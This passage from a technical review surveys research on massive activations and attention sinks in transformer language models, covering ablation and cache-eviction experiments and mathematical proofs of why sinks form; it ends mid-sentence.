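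Researchers studying model compression had already identified some of these neurons. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for individual entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connect an extreme neuron output to an extreme value in the residual stream. They call such an entry a super weight. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight is in layer 2 and connects neuron 7890 to dimension 2533. In Llama 2 13B, it is in layer 4 and connects neuron 7678 to dimension 4743. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in both dimensions.

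The single-neuron pattern is especially clear in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Three of its six super weights connect neuron 808 in one layer to dimensions 525, 1113 and 1693, and the other three connect neuron 2723, two layers later, to the same dimensions.

When Yu and colleagues set the super weight of the original Llama 7B to zero, the massive activation shrank by 75%, so the rest must come from other weights. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

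Yu and colleagues then restored the massive activation to its original value while leaving the super weight at zero. Accuracy rose to only about 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. The super weight therefore does more than produce the massive activation, perhaps because it affects the same dimension at every token, not only the first.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) examines the input weights of the same neurons. It defines "massive weights" as the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to the neurons with the largest outputs in one early layer. In Llama 2 7B, the top neuron is again 7890. In Llama 3 8B, the rows for the top five neurons make up about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. When Oh and colleagues set all other rows of the two matrices in that layer to zero, average accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 71.0%. The block therefore seems to contribute little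 to accuracy on these tests beyond producing the massive activations.

The same change reduced Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 80.1% to 59.4%, and models of this size needed about 30 neurons to keep their performance. The single-neuron explanation therefore fits smaller models better than larger ones.

Each layer of Mixtral has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to two of them. In the layer where massive activations arise, the router gives one expert almost all the weight for the BOS token, so the neurons that produce the massive activations can belong to a single expert.

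### How the first token triggers the block

A token gets massive activations only if its vector points in the trigger direction when it reaches the block. Attention in the earlier layers explains why the first token usually does. The first token attends only to itself, so queries and keys have no effect on the result. If $h_1$ is its normalized vector, the output of the attention block is

$$F_{\text{attn}}(h_1)=\sum_{m} W_O^{(m)\top}W_V^{(m)\top}h_1 = W_{VO}^\top h_1 ,$$

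where $m$ runs over the heads and $W_V^{(m)}$ and $W_O^{(m)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $m$. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same in every prompt, so training can adjust it until nearly any word in first position ends up pointing in the trigger direction. A later token also takes in values from earlier ones, in proportions that change with the text.

Wang and colleagues approximated the feed-forward block in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B by a matrix and found one input direction that it amplifies far more than any other. Tokens in first position had a component of about 1.5 in this direction, and the same tokens in second position usually had a much smaller one. The block increased the average length of first-token vectors from 3.5 to 932. When Wang and colleagues removed the component just before the block, the large vectors no longer appeared, so the component is a cause of them.

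Even random starting vectors that never appeared in training grew longer in first position than the vectors of ordinary later tokens, which average 47 in length after layer 2. The early layers therefore turn a wide range of vectors towards the trigger direction. Some random vectors stayed shorter than those of real words, which fits the finding that the few tokens without massive activations in first position have starting vectors close to their random initial values.

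But a fixed linear map doesn't guarantee that the first token's vector points in the direction that produces massive activations. Oh and colleagues found that an ordinary word in first position has no massive activations in Mistral 7B. In their example, the massive activations were at the first full stop. When they put a BOS token first, the massive activations appeared at that token instead of the full stop.

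### How delimiters trigger the block

A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to every token before it, so the first token's isolation can't directly explain the full stop's massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that some delimiters are effectively isolated too. The starting vectors of these tokens are nearly parallel to the vector of learned scales applied after RMSNorm, so scaling makes them unusually long. In many early-layer heads, the delimiter then attends to itself, whatever came before it. The attention block therefore acts on the delimiter's vector much as it does on a first token's, and turns it in the same direction.

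Wang and colleagues found evidence that attention is not needed for this. They removed all attention blocks from Llama 2 7B and ran every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own. Most tokens no longer grew large in layer 2. Four of the five that grew largest also have massive activations outside the first position: the full stop, its Chinese equivalent, the line break and the BOS token. The feed-forward blocks alone can therefore turn these tokens in the trigger direction. The tokens' attention to themselves may help, or it may only prevent other tokens from interfering.

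Attention must still play some part. In Llama 2 7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations. This model uses positions only to compute attention scores, so without attention every full stop would have the same vector, and all of them would have massive activations. Something in the earlier text must therefore suppress massive activations at later full stops. The experiment with Mistral 7B is further evidence of this, because a BOS token at the start can affect a later full stop only through attention. The idea that delimiters attend to themselves does not explain why the second full stop in a text behaves differently from the first.

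### What normalization does to a massive activation

A value of 2,622 never reaches an attention head in that form, because RMSNorm first rescales the whole vector. Take a token in Llama 2 7B, where $d = 4{,}096$ and $\sqrt d = 64$. Suppose two of its values have magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 and the other 4,094 have magnitudes of 0.2. The length of the vector is

$$\sqrt{2622^2+1547^2+4094\times 0.2^2}\approx 3{,}044,$$

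so RMSNorm multiplies every value by $64/3044 \approx 0.021$. The two large values become about 55 and 32.5, and the others about 0.004. In a token without massive activations, whose values all have magnitudes of 0.2, each would become 1. The massive activations thus reduce everything else in the vector to about 1/240 of its usual size. After normalization, the other 4,094 values have a combined length of about 0.27, compared with 64 for the whole vector. Whatever they encode about the word is still present, but it is very faint.

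The size of the massive activations hardly affects the normalized vector as long as their ratio stays the same. The next two largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B are 802 and 477. A token with these values in the same two dimensions would have a raw vector less than a third as long, but normalization would turn the two values into about 55.0 and 32.7. This is why an attention head receives almost identical inputs from tokens with different words and different raw magnitudes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of such tokens differ before layer 2 adds the large values and have cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards.

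### How a constant vector becomes a sink

A head computes a token's key by multiplying its normalized vector by $W_K$. With only two values of any size, the key is approximately

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55\,w_a + 32.5\,w_b ,$$

up to the signs of the two values. Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W_K$ for the two massive dimensions. The head effectively has a fixed key for all such tokens, and training can adjust it through two rows without much effect on the keys of other words. The same reasoning applies to values: if the corresponding rows of $W_V$ are small or cancel each other, every sink token has a short value vector in that head.

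A fixed key alone doesn't attract attention. Gu and colleagues split the dot product between a query and a key into three factors:

$$q^\top k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos(q,k)$$

In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is shorter than other keys, which tends to reduce its scores. It still gets the highest scores because the angle between it and the queries is small. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that once massive activations have appeared, many scores for ordinary tokens are negative, while those for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive.

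A short key can outscore longer ones if its direction is closer to the query's. For illustration, take a head with dimension 128 and a query of length 15. Let the sink's key have length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 with the query, and let ordinary keys have length 15 and a cosine of −0.35. After division by $\sqrt{128}$, the sink's score is $15\times5\times0.3/11.3\approx 2.0$, and the other keys' scores are $-15\times15\times0.35/11.3\approx-7.0$. The gap of 9 is nearly the same as in the earlier example, where a sink drew 90% of the attention among 1,000 tokens.

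The key of a token with massive activations is nearly constant in every head, but not every head is a sink head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the difference to the queries. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to other keys. In other heads, they are about equally far from both, so the sink has no advantage and attention depends on the text.

This explanation is plausible and agrees with the angles that Gu and colleagues measured, but the direct evidence for it is limited. It consists of two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the queries and keys in one representative head of each kind, and t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

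The explanation also accounts for heads that are dormant on some tokens and active on others. The sink's key stays the same, but each token has its own query. In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, for example, the query of the token after an apostrophe would have to match the apostrophe's key better than it matches the BOS token's key.

### The single-layer account

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one layer in each model, which they call the "Massive Emergence Layer". In Qwen3 4B, their main example, it is layer 7. They tested inputs from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens long, including mathematical problems and open-ended text, and the first token's activation always became massive in the same layer.

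Shi and colleagues attribute the massive activation partly to the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block, unlike Sun, Canziani and colleagues. In layer 7, the first token's vector is much longer than other tokens' vectors after this step. RMSNorm without learned scales would give every vector the same length, so the difference must come from the learned scale for each dimension. Shi and colleagues confirmed that the first token's values are concentrated in dimensions with large scales.

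To separate the effects of the two components, they removed each in turn. Without the normalization step, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. They conclude that the feed-forward block mainly creates and sustains massive activations, while the normalization step influences their size.

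The disagreement about RMSNorm is mostly about where the learned scales are counted. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold them into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, so they are already part of the matrices $S_k$. The claim about a single layer is more doubtful. If large values still appear when that layer has no feed-forward block, other layers must be able to produce them too, even if those values don't last.

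Shi and colleagues also argue that sinks result from the fixed direction of massive activations, not from softmax. But both explanations can be true, since softmax creates surplus attention and a fixed key can receive it. They also report a sink in layer 7, where attention comes before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activation, and attribute it to a fixed direction that the first token already had. If that is correct, a token can become a sink before it has a massive activation, which agrees with the finding that models retrained with other normalization keep their sinks.

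### Where the vector sits in the residual stream

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found the same vector by asking which parts of the residual stream affect the model's predictions. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every vocabulary token. Cancedda used singular value decomposition to split the stream into perpendicular directions and ranked them by their influence on these scores. The weakest 5%, or 256 of 5,120 dimensions in Llama 2 13B, form what Cancedda calls the "dark" subspace.

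The feed-forward block in layer 4 writes a very long vector into this subspace at the BOS token. The vector stays there until the last few layers, where feed-forward blocks and attention heads erase it and replace it with a prediction of the token after BOS. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the vector first appears in layer 4 of this model and that both feed-forward blocks and attention heads cancel it.

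Cancedda then tested whether the dark subspace matters at tokens other than BOS. Filtering out the dark part of the BOS token alone sharply raised the model's prediction error, but swapping the dark parts of the other tokens between texts had no comparable effect. The model therefore depends on the dark subspace mainly for the attention sink. The subspace may be useful for this because a large constant there interferes little with the choice of the next token.

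Some other tokens in Llama 2 13B also receive steady attention from many later ones. Cancedda expected their vectors to resemble that of the BOS token. From about a third of the way through the model, they had unusually large dark components, but their cosine similarity with the BOS token was close to zero. This is unsurprising, because only the first token in this model has massive activations, so the other tokens' normalized vectors should look different. They may be sinks of a different kind, but Cancedda's criterion was an average attention of only 1.8%, far below the usual 30% for a sink head.

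### Agreement across models

The studies agree most closely on Llama 2. Five methods point to layer 2 in the 7B model: the size of the residual stream, the quadratic form, the linear approximation, the search for super weights and the dark subspace. All except the linear approximation also point to layer 4 in the 13B model. The methods use the same weights, so they aren't independent experiments, but an error in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

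Findings agree less for other models. Oh and colleagues place the origin in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, but Shi and colleagues list layer 6 for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 for its chat version. Yu and colleagues found super weights in four layers of OLMo 7B, ranging from the second to the twenty-fifth, which is hard to reconcile with a single origin. In Phi-2, massive activations build up over many layers.

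The quadratic derivation also does not cover every model with massive activations. GPT-2 and Pythia have them, but their feed-forward blocks do not multiply two projections of the input, so the squaring argument does not apply. Wang and colleagues cover such models with their linear approximation, which identifies the trigger direction without requiring a product. The most widely shared pattern is that early layers add a large vector with a nearly fixed direction, the residual stream preserves it, and late layers remove it. The number of layers and neurons involved, and the tokens that trigger them, depend on the model.

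## Interventions on trained models: what breaks when they are altered

A model's weights show how it builds a massive activation and a sink, but not whether the rest of the model uses them. To find out, researchers change one part of a trained model and measure how much worse it performs. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token. At a perplexity of 5, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

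### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues altered the massive activations in two Llama 2 models, setting them either to zero (zero ablation) or to their averages over 100 texts (mean ablation). They made each change once, in the layer where massive activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense tests.

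| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
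| Llama 2 13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

In the 7B model, zeroing just four massive activations was enough to make performance collapse. Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so neither model kept any measurable ability. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not reduce performance.

Together, the two ablations support the view that massive activations are constant biases, like the term $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, which is the same for every input $x$. Mean ablation would erase any information they carried about a particular text, but it does not raise perplexity, which suggests that their values hardly depend on the text. Zero ablation does harm the model, which suggests that later layers rely on them.

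The largest activation in the 7B model has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, about 700 times the median activation magnitude. Mean ablation fixes this activation at its mean, which often shifts it by far more than the size of an ordinary activation. The shift does little harm because RMSNorm removes most of the variation before the vector reaches an attention head or feed-forward block.

Zero ablation, by contrast, removes a constant and also enlarges the token's other values after normalization. In the earlier Llama 2 7B example, the massive activations reduced those values to about 1/240 of their usual size. Without the massive activations, RMSNorm brings them back to full size. Every later head then computes the first token's key and value from a vector unlike any the model produced in training. The collapse could come from the missing constant, the unfamiliar vector, or both.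 Mean ablation largely avoids this problem because it keeps the vector within its normal range.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the large version of the vision model CLIP. Zeroing its two largest activations in layer 13 substantially reduced its image classification accuracy, but setting them to their means made almost no difference.

### The constant part of the attention output

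A constant at one or two tokens can affect all the others because, as noted earlier, the sink tokens' part of the attention output is nearly the same at every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed this by splitting the output for token $k$ into two sums, where $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations:

$$o_k = \sum_{i\in C} A_{ki}\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{i\notin C} A_{ki}\,v_i$$

For the example prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in Llama 2 7B, $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum also looked much the same for other prompts, so it acts as a bias. The second sum carries the content of the text.

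The value vectors $v_i$ do not depend on $k$, so the first sum can vary only through the attention weights. If a head has one sink and gives it between 90% and 98% of the attention, the sink's contribution varies by less than 10%. But in a head that switches between the sink and another token, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, the sink's contribution shrinks whenever the head becomes active, so it is more a default output than a constant. The bias interpretation fits best for heads that are dormant on almost every input.

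### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

The next intervention makes the sink token unavailable without editing the residual stream. When a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but this works only until the first token is dropped.

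Xiao and colleagues measured how removing the first tokens from the cache affects perplexity on a book of 65,000 tokens. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60.

They also varied how many initial tokens were kept in the cache, testing on 400,000 tokens of books. The cache held 4,096 tokens in total for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the other models.

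| Model | Perplexity with no first tokens | With one | With four | With eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping the first four tokens, and later studies have adopted this number, but only Llama 2 7B benefits from keeping more than one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models come to use several first tokens as sinks if their training texts don't all begin with the same token. Removing the first tokens raises Falcon's perplexity by about half and Llama 2 7B's more than 300-fold.

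One missing token can do so much harm because the softmax makes attention weights sum to 1. In the earlier example, the first token has 90% of the attention. Without it, the weights of the other 999 tokens rise about tenfold, and the head writes about ten times as much of their content into the residual stream. In a model where most heads are sink heads, this happens in many heads at once.

Losing the text outside the window is not the main cause of the damage. A slower method keeps the same recent tokens but recomputes all their keys and values at each step, as if the text began at the start of the window. It loses the same text, yet its perplexity is about as good as with the retained sinks. After recomputation, the oldest token in the window attends only to itself, as any first token does, so it can become a new sink.

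Xiao and colleagues call their method StreamingLLM. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, not in the full text, which keeps the positions within the range the model was trained on. Perplexity stayed stable for 4 million tokens, and each step was up to 22 times faster than with recomputation. The researchers also fed chat versions of Llama 2 a continuous stream of school science questions. With StreamingLLM, the 70B model answered 91.4% of the easier questions correctly, compared with 91.3% when it saw each question separately and 0.1% with a plain window.

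### Retained sinks restore fluency but not memory

The retained tokens can't hold a summary of later text, because the causal mask keeps them from attending to it. Recent work confirms that keeping the sinks does not help a model use text that has left the window.

*Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) tested fluency and memory separately. After 128,000 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5.40 times its level on short texts with a plain window, and 1.04 times with retained sinks. Both versions recalled 97–98% of facts still in the cache. For facts from two window lengths earlier, both scored 26%, about chance, while a model with a full cache stayed above 96%.

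In a broader comparison, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, restricted attention in 11 models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Each token could attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. Without any retraining, the models kept 99.0% of their average score on six multiple-choice tests. (The scores for one of them, QwQ-32B, are identical with and without the window on all six tests, which looks like an error, but leaving it out hardly changes the average.)

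Tasks that require the model to write out its reasoning or find a distant detail gave very different results. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct fell from 75.6% to zero, but recovered to 41.7% with a window of 512 tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find information hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text, it succeeded almost every time with full attention, but only 19–23% of the time with a 512-token window and sinks.

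A good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a change to attention is harmless, because many of the questions are short and the model only has to rank a few given answers. Information can also travel further than one attention window, since each layer can pass it on to tokens the previous layer could not reach.

Some systems limit the cache only in certain heads. Su and colleagues describe one, DuoAttention, that keeps the full cache for heads that retrieve distant information and only the sinks and recent tokens for the other heads.

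### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues removed the sink to test whether it limits how far information spreads between tokens, as their mathematical bound on over-mixing suggests. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much each token's vector changed in each layer. They ran this test with and without the BOS token at the start of the prompt.

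Without the BOS token, changing one word disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more. The four plotted heads also spread their attention more evenly. In a related test, the model was given increasingly long prompts that asked it to add numbers. Without the BOS token, the tokens' vectors in the last layer were more alike, as measured by their distance from their average, and this effect grew with the length of the prompt.

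These results are what we would expect if sinks limit mixing. But removing the BOS token from Gemma 7B also removes its massive activations, as the surveys found, and gives the model a kind of input it was not trained to handle. The stronger disturbance may therefore be partly due to the model malfunctioning.

The damage from removing the BOS token depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters, some of them always with a BOS token in first position. When they removed the token from the input of one such model, the sink rate fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). A model trained without a fixed BOS token had a sink rate of 65% and a loss of about 2.7 whether or not the input began with one. A fairer test of over-mixing would compare two models that predict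 text equally well but differ in sink strength.

### Removing sink heads

If a dormant head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, removing the whole head should do little harm. Removing the sink token is different because it forces the head to attend to other tokens.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested the effect of removing inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They compared 12 ways to score how inactive a head is, based on its attention weights, its value vectors or its output. For each input, they set the outputs of the most inactive heads to zero, so a head could be removed on one question and kept on the next. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

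On average, 12.2% of heads could be removed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, compared with only 4.6% when heads were chosen by their attention to the first token. The comparison slightly favors the higher figure, which uses the best of 11 scores for each model, while the lower one uses a single score. Still, one score, which measures the length of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer, ranked among the top three in 13 of the 14 models.

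A strong sink is therefore an imperfect sign that a head is inactive. The head may still collect information from other tokens, and zeroing its output also removes any constant that the sink contributes. Mean ablation would preserve that constant, so the share of heads that do nothing specific to the input could be higher than 12%.

Heads can also be inactive without attending strongly to the first token. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, only about 15% of heads gave the first token more than 7.7% of their attention on MMLU, yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 19.5% of the model's heads. The base version of this model has no massive activations.

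Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently. They ranked heads by their average attention to the first token on MMLU questions and zeroed the output weights of the highest-ranked ones, sparing the first and last layers. Removing a single head with a strong sink had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, except for some heads in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results of removing many heads at once. In every row, the GSM8K column is for removing 12.5% of heads.

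| Model | Heads removed | Multiple-choice average | WikiText perplexity | GSM8K (12.5% removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Again, much of the damage does not show up in multiple-choice scores. Qwen3 4B lost less than one percentage point on these tests, but its accuracy on math problems fell by more than half. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity more than doubled. Removing sink heads still did less damage than removing heads chosen in other ways. When Sok and colleagues chose which components of Qwen3 4B to remove by the size of their weights, its GSM8K accuracy fell to 1.7%.

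The losses on GSM8K may be consistent with the idea that dormant heads do nothing. The ranking came from MMLU, and a head that is dormant on general-knowledge questions may be active in arithmetic. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing heads separately for each input. The losses may also come from small errors that add up when a model writes a long solution. Measuring the sink scores on math problems and repeating the removal would help distinguish these explanations.

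### Masking part of the first token's vector

Shi and colleagues tried to weaken the sink without removing it. They argue that the first token's nearly constant vector makes attention too rigid. Their method, WeMask, starts at the layer where massive activations emerge. Before the vector enters an attention block, WeMask sets the dimensions with the largest learned RMSNorm scales to zero.

The main test used an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, which averaged 64.43% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning without masking. Masking 10% of the dimensions, without further training, raised the average to 64.91%. The average was 64.63% with 70% masked, but only 37.89% with the whole vector masked.

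The gain of half a percentage point is small, and it did not appear in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same masking without further training slightly lowered the score on all five tests. The largest improvement was on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Qwen3 4B's score on it rose from 66.2% to 74.0% with 70% of the dimensions masked.

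The choice of dimensions matters much more than their number. Shi and colleagues also masked the dimensions with the largest activations, and accuracy on PIQA, which has two options per question, fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, no better than guessing. This resembles the collapse that Sun, Chen and colleagues caused by zeroing massive activations in Llama 2. Masking random dimensions reduced PIQA accuracy to 56.0%.

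It also casts doubt on the explanation for WeMask's gains. If the method removed the dimensions with massive activations, it should have caused a similar collapse. Since masking even 70% of dimensions was harmless, the massive activations are probably in the unmasked 30%, where the learned scales are smallest. WeMask would then mostly change the vector's smaller values and leave the constant intact.

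Masking the whole vector in the finished model lowered its score by 26.5 percentage points. When Shi and colleagues applied the same mask during fine-tuning, so that the model could adapt, it scored 62.24%, only 2.2 points below the unmasked model. Most of that drop therefore came from giving the model a vector it had never encountered in training. The results show that the trained model depends on this vector, but not that a model needs it to do well, or why training produced it.

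The adapted model may still have a sink. In a head without bias terms, a vector of zeros gives the first token a key and a value of zero. Its score is then 0 for every query, so it can receive most of the attention if the other tokens' scores are negative enough, and it adds nothing to the output.

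## Mathematical arguments for why sinks form

There are two mathematical arguments for why training produces sinks. The first is that a single attention head often needs to add nothing to the residual stream. The second is that too much exchange of information between tokens across the whole network would make their vectors too similar.

### Heads need a way to do nothing

In 2023 Evan Miller published an essay called "Attention Is Off By One", which treats it as a design error that softmax gives a head no way to attend to nothing. Miller's remedy is to add 1 to the denominator:

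$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

With Miller's formula, all weights are close to zero if all scores are strongly negative. Since $e^0=1$, the formula is equivalent to ordinary softmax with one extra token that always has a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. In the earlier example, a first token with a score of 9.1 took 90% of the attention, leaving 10% for 999 tokens with a score of 0. With Miller's formula, a head could instead give each of those 999 tokens a score of −9.1. They would again get about 10% in total, but no real token would have to receive the rest. On this view, an attention sink is a learned substitute for the 1 that ordinary softmax lacks in its denominator.

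Shortly before Miller's essay, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, had traced large activations to the same problem. They wanted to store a model's internal values in 8 bits, which is difficult if a few values are far larger than the rest. They counted any value more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier, a much looser criterion than the one for massive activations. In the output of two late feed-forward blocks of BERT, over 97% of the outliers were at separators, full stops and commas. One head they examined closely put almost all its attention on these tokens, whose value vectors were small.

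In one explanation, a head leaves a token unchanged by giving most of its attention to uninformative tokens with small value vectors. This requires a wide gap between attention scores, and an infinite one if the other weights are to be exactly zero. Because normalization shrinks large inputs, the preceding feed-forward block must output very large values to produce a wide gap. Softmax weights never reach zero, so training keeps pushing the gap wider and these outliers keep growing.

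The last step gets the direction of growth right, but the gradient shrinks quickly. Let $g$ be the gap between the sink's score and the scores of $n$ other tokens. When $g$ is large, those tokens together get about $ne^{-g}$ of the attention. If the model's error is proportional to this share, gradient descent widens the gap at a rate proportional to $e^{-g}$, so $g$ grows logarithmically with training time. Training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to $g$.

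The third step also leaves the size of massive activations unexplained. The need for a wide gap can explain why a few values dominate the vector, but not why they grow so far beyond that point. In a Llama 2 7B vector with one large value and 4,095 values of magnitude 0.2, no value can exceed 64 after RMSNorm. A raw value of 128 already becomes 63.7, yet the model's largest massive activation is about 20 times that raw value. A possible reason is that further growth makes the key more constant by reducing the combined length of the other values after normalization from 6.4 to 0.3.

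Small value vectors at sink tokens, by contrast, follow directly from the no-op argument, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved in a short lemma. Suppose a head gives a token at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and its output has a length of at most $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, the other tokens contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

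$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $V_{\max}=1$, the limit is 0.12. The lemma assumes a sink and doesn't show that a head needs one. A head could instead spread its attention over many tokens whose values cancel. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for some random vectors and to reproduce the others. In the runs they tested, it learned a sink with a near-zero value rather than cancellation.

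### A task that cannot be solved without a sink

Yuval Ran-Milo rules out cancellation for one task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. Each text in the task starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token at a random position $j$. Three numbers in each token's vector mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining numbers are its content, which is random for every token except BOS, whose content is zero. At the trigger, the head should output the average of all tokens so far, leaving out BOS. Everywhere else it should output zero:

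$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x^{(k)}, \qquad y^{(i)}=0 \ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

Ran-Milo defines a model's loss as its largest error at any position in any possible text. The proof shows that for every $\epsilon, \delta > 0$ there is an error level $\eta$ such that, if a one-layer softmax model has a loss of at most $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every token other than the trigger gives BOS at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention.

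The proof starts with very short texts. Let $V=W_OW_V$ be the matrix that converts a token's vector into what the head writes if it attends to that token alone. BOS attends only to itself and should output zero to within $\eta$, so its value has length at most $\eta$. An ordinary token $z$ in second position outputs a mix of the values of BOS and $z$, which must also be within $\eta$ of zero. The BOS part has length at most $\eta$, and there is no third token whose value could cancel that of $z$, so $A_{22}\lVert Vz\rVert\le 2\eta$.

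Adding tokens to a text can only lower the softmax weights of the tokens already there. So in longer texts, too, the vector that any one ordinary token contributes to a non-trigger token has norm at most $4\eta$.

Suppose the model has no sink. Then, in some fraction of texts, a token before the trigger gives more than $\epsilon$ of its attention to tokens other than BOS, and at least one of those tokens gets a weight of at least $\gamma$. That token's value vector can't be longer than $4\eta/\gamma$, which is almost zero. Because content is random, many different tokens must have value vectors this short. Two of them, $z$ and $z'$, differ in a single content number by a fixed amount.

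Next, place each of these two tokens between BOS and the same trigger $t$. At the trigger, the correct outputs are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$. The head's actual output for the first text is

$$A_{31}\,Ve_1 + A_{32}\,Vz + A_{33}\,Vt ,$$

where $e_1$ is the vector of BOS. The first two terms are nearly zero for both $z$ and $z'$, which leaves a multiple of $Vt$. The head can make this vector longer or shorter but can't turn it. Since tokens have at least two content numbers, we can choose $z$ and $z'$ to differ in a direction that $Vt$ doesn't cover. At least one output is then wrong by a fixed amount, which is impossible if $\eta$ is small enough.

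For positions after the trigger, Ran-Milo first shows that later tokens cannot give the trigger more than a little attention, because its value is not small. Ran-Milo then moves the trigger to the end of the text, so that these positions come before it and the first proof covers them.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that a token's value vector is the same for every token that attends to it. Ordinary tokens must have informative values for the trigger to use, so non-trigger tokens have to avoid attending to them and can attend only to BOS. The same constraint applies to the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

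The proof's constants are very loose. For texts of 16 tokens with content between −1 and 1, and with $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, the proof applies only if the error is below about two millionths. Ran-Milo trained models on such texts only until the error was below 0.01, but tokens other than the trigger still put nearly all of their attention on BOS, with hardly any variation over 1,000 test texts. Either a much tighter proof is possible, or training favors sinks even where the task doesn't strictly require them.

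### More layers, and attention without softmax

The result for several layers is weaker. A model with a small enough error must have a sink in at least one layer, at one or more non-trigger positions. Ran-Milo proves this for a stack of attention layers without residual connections, feed-forward blocks or normalization. In such a stack, the final output is still a weighted average of the input tokens, multiplied by the product of all the layers' value matrices. The second token's weight on itself in this average is

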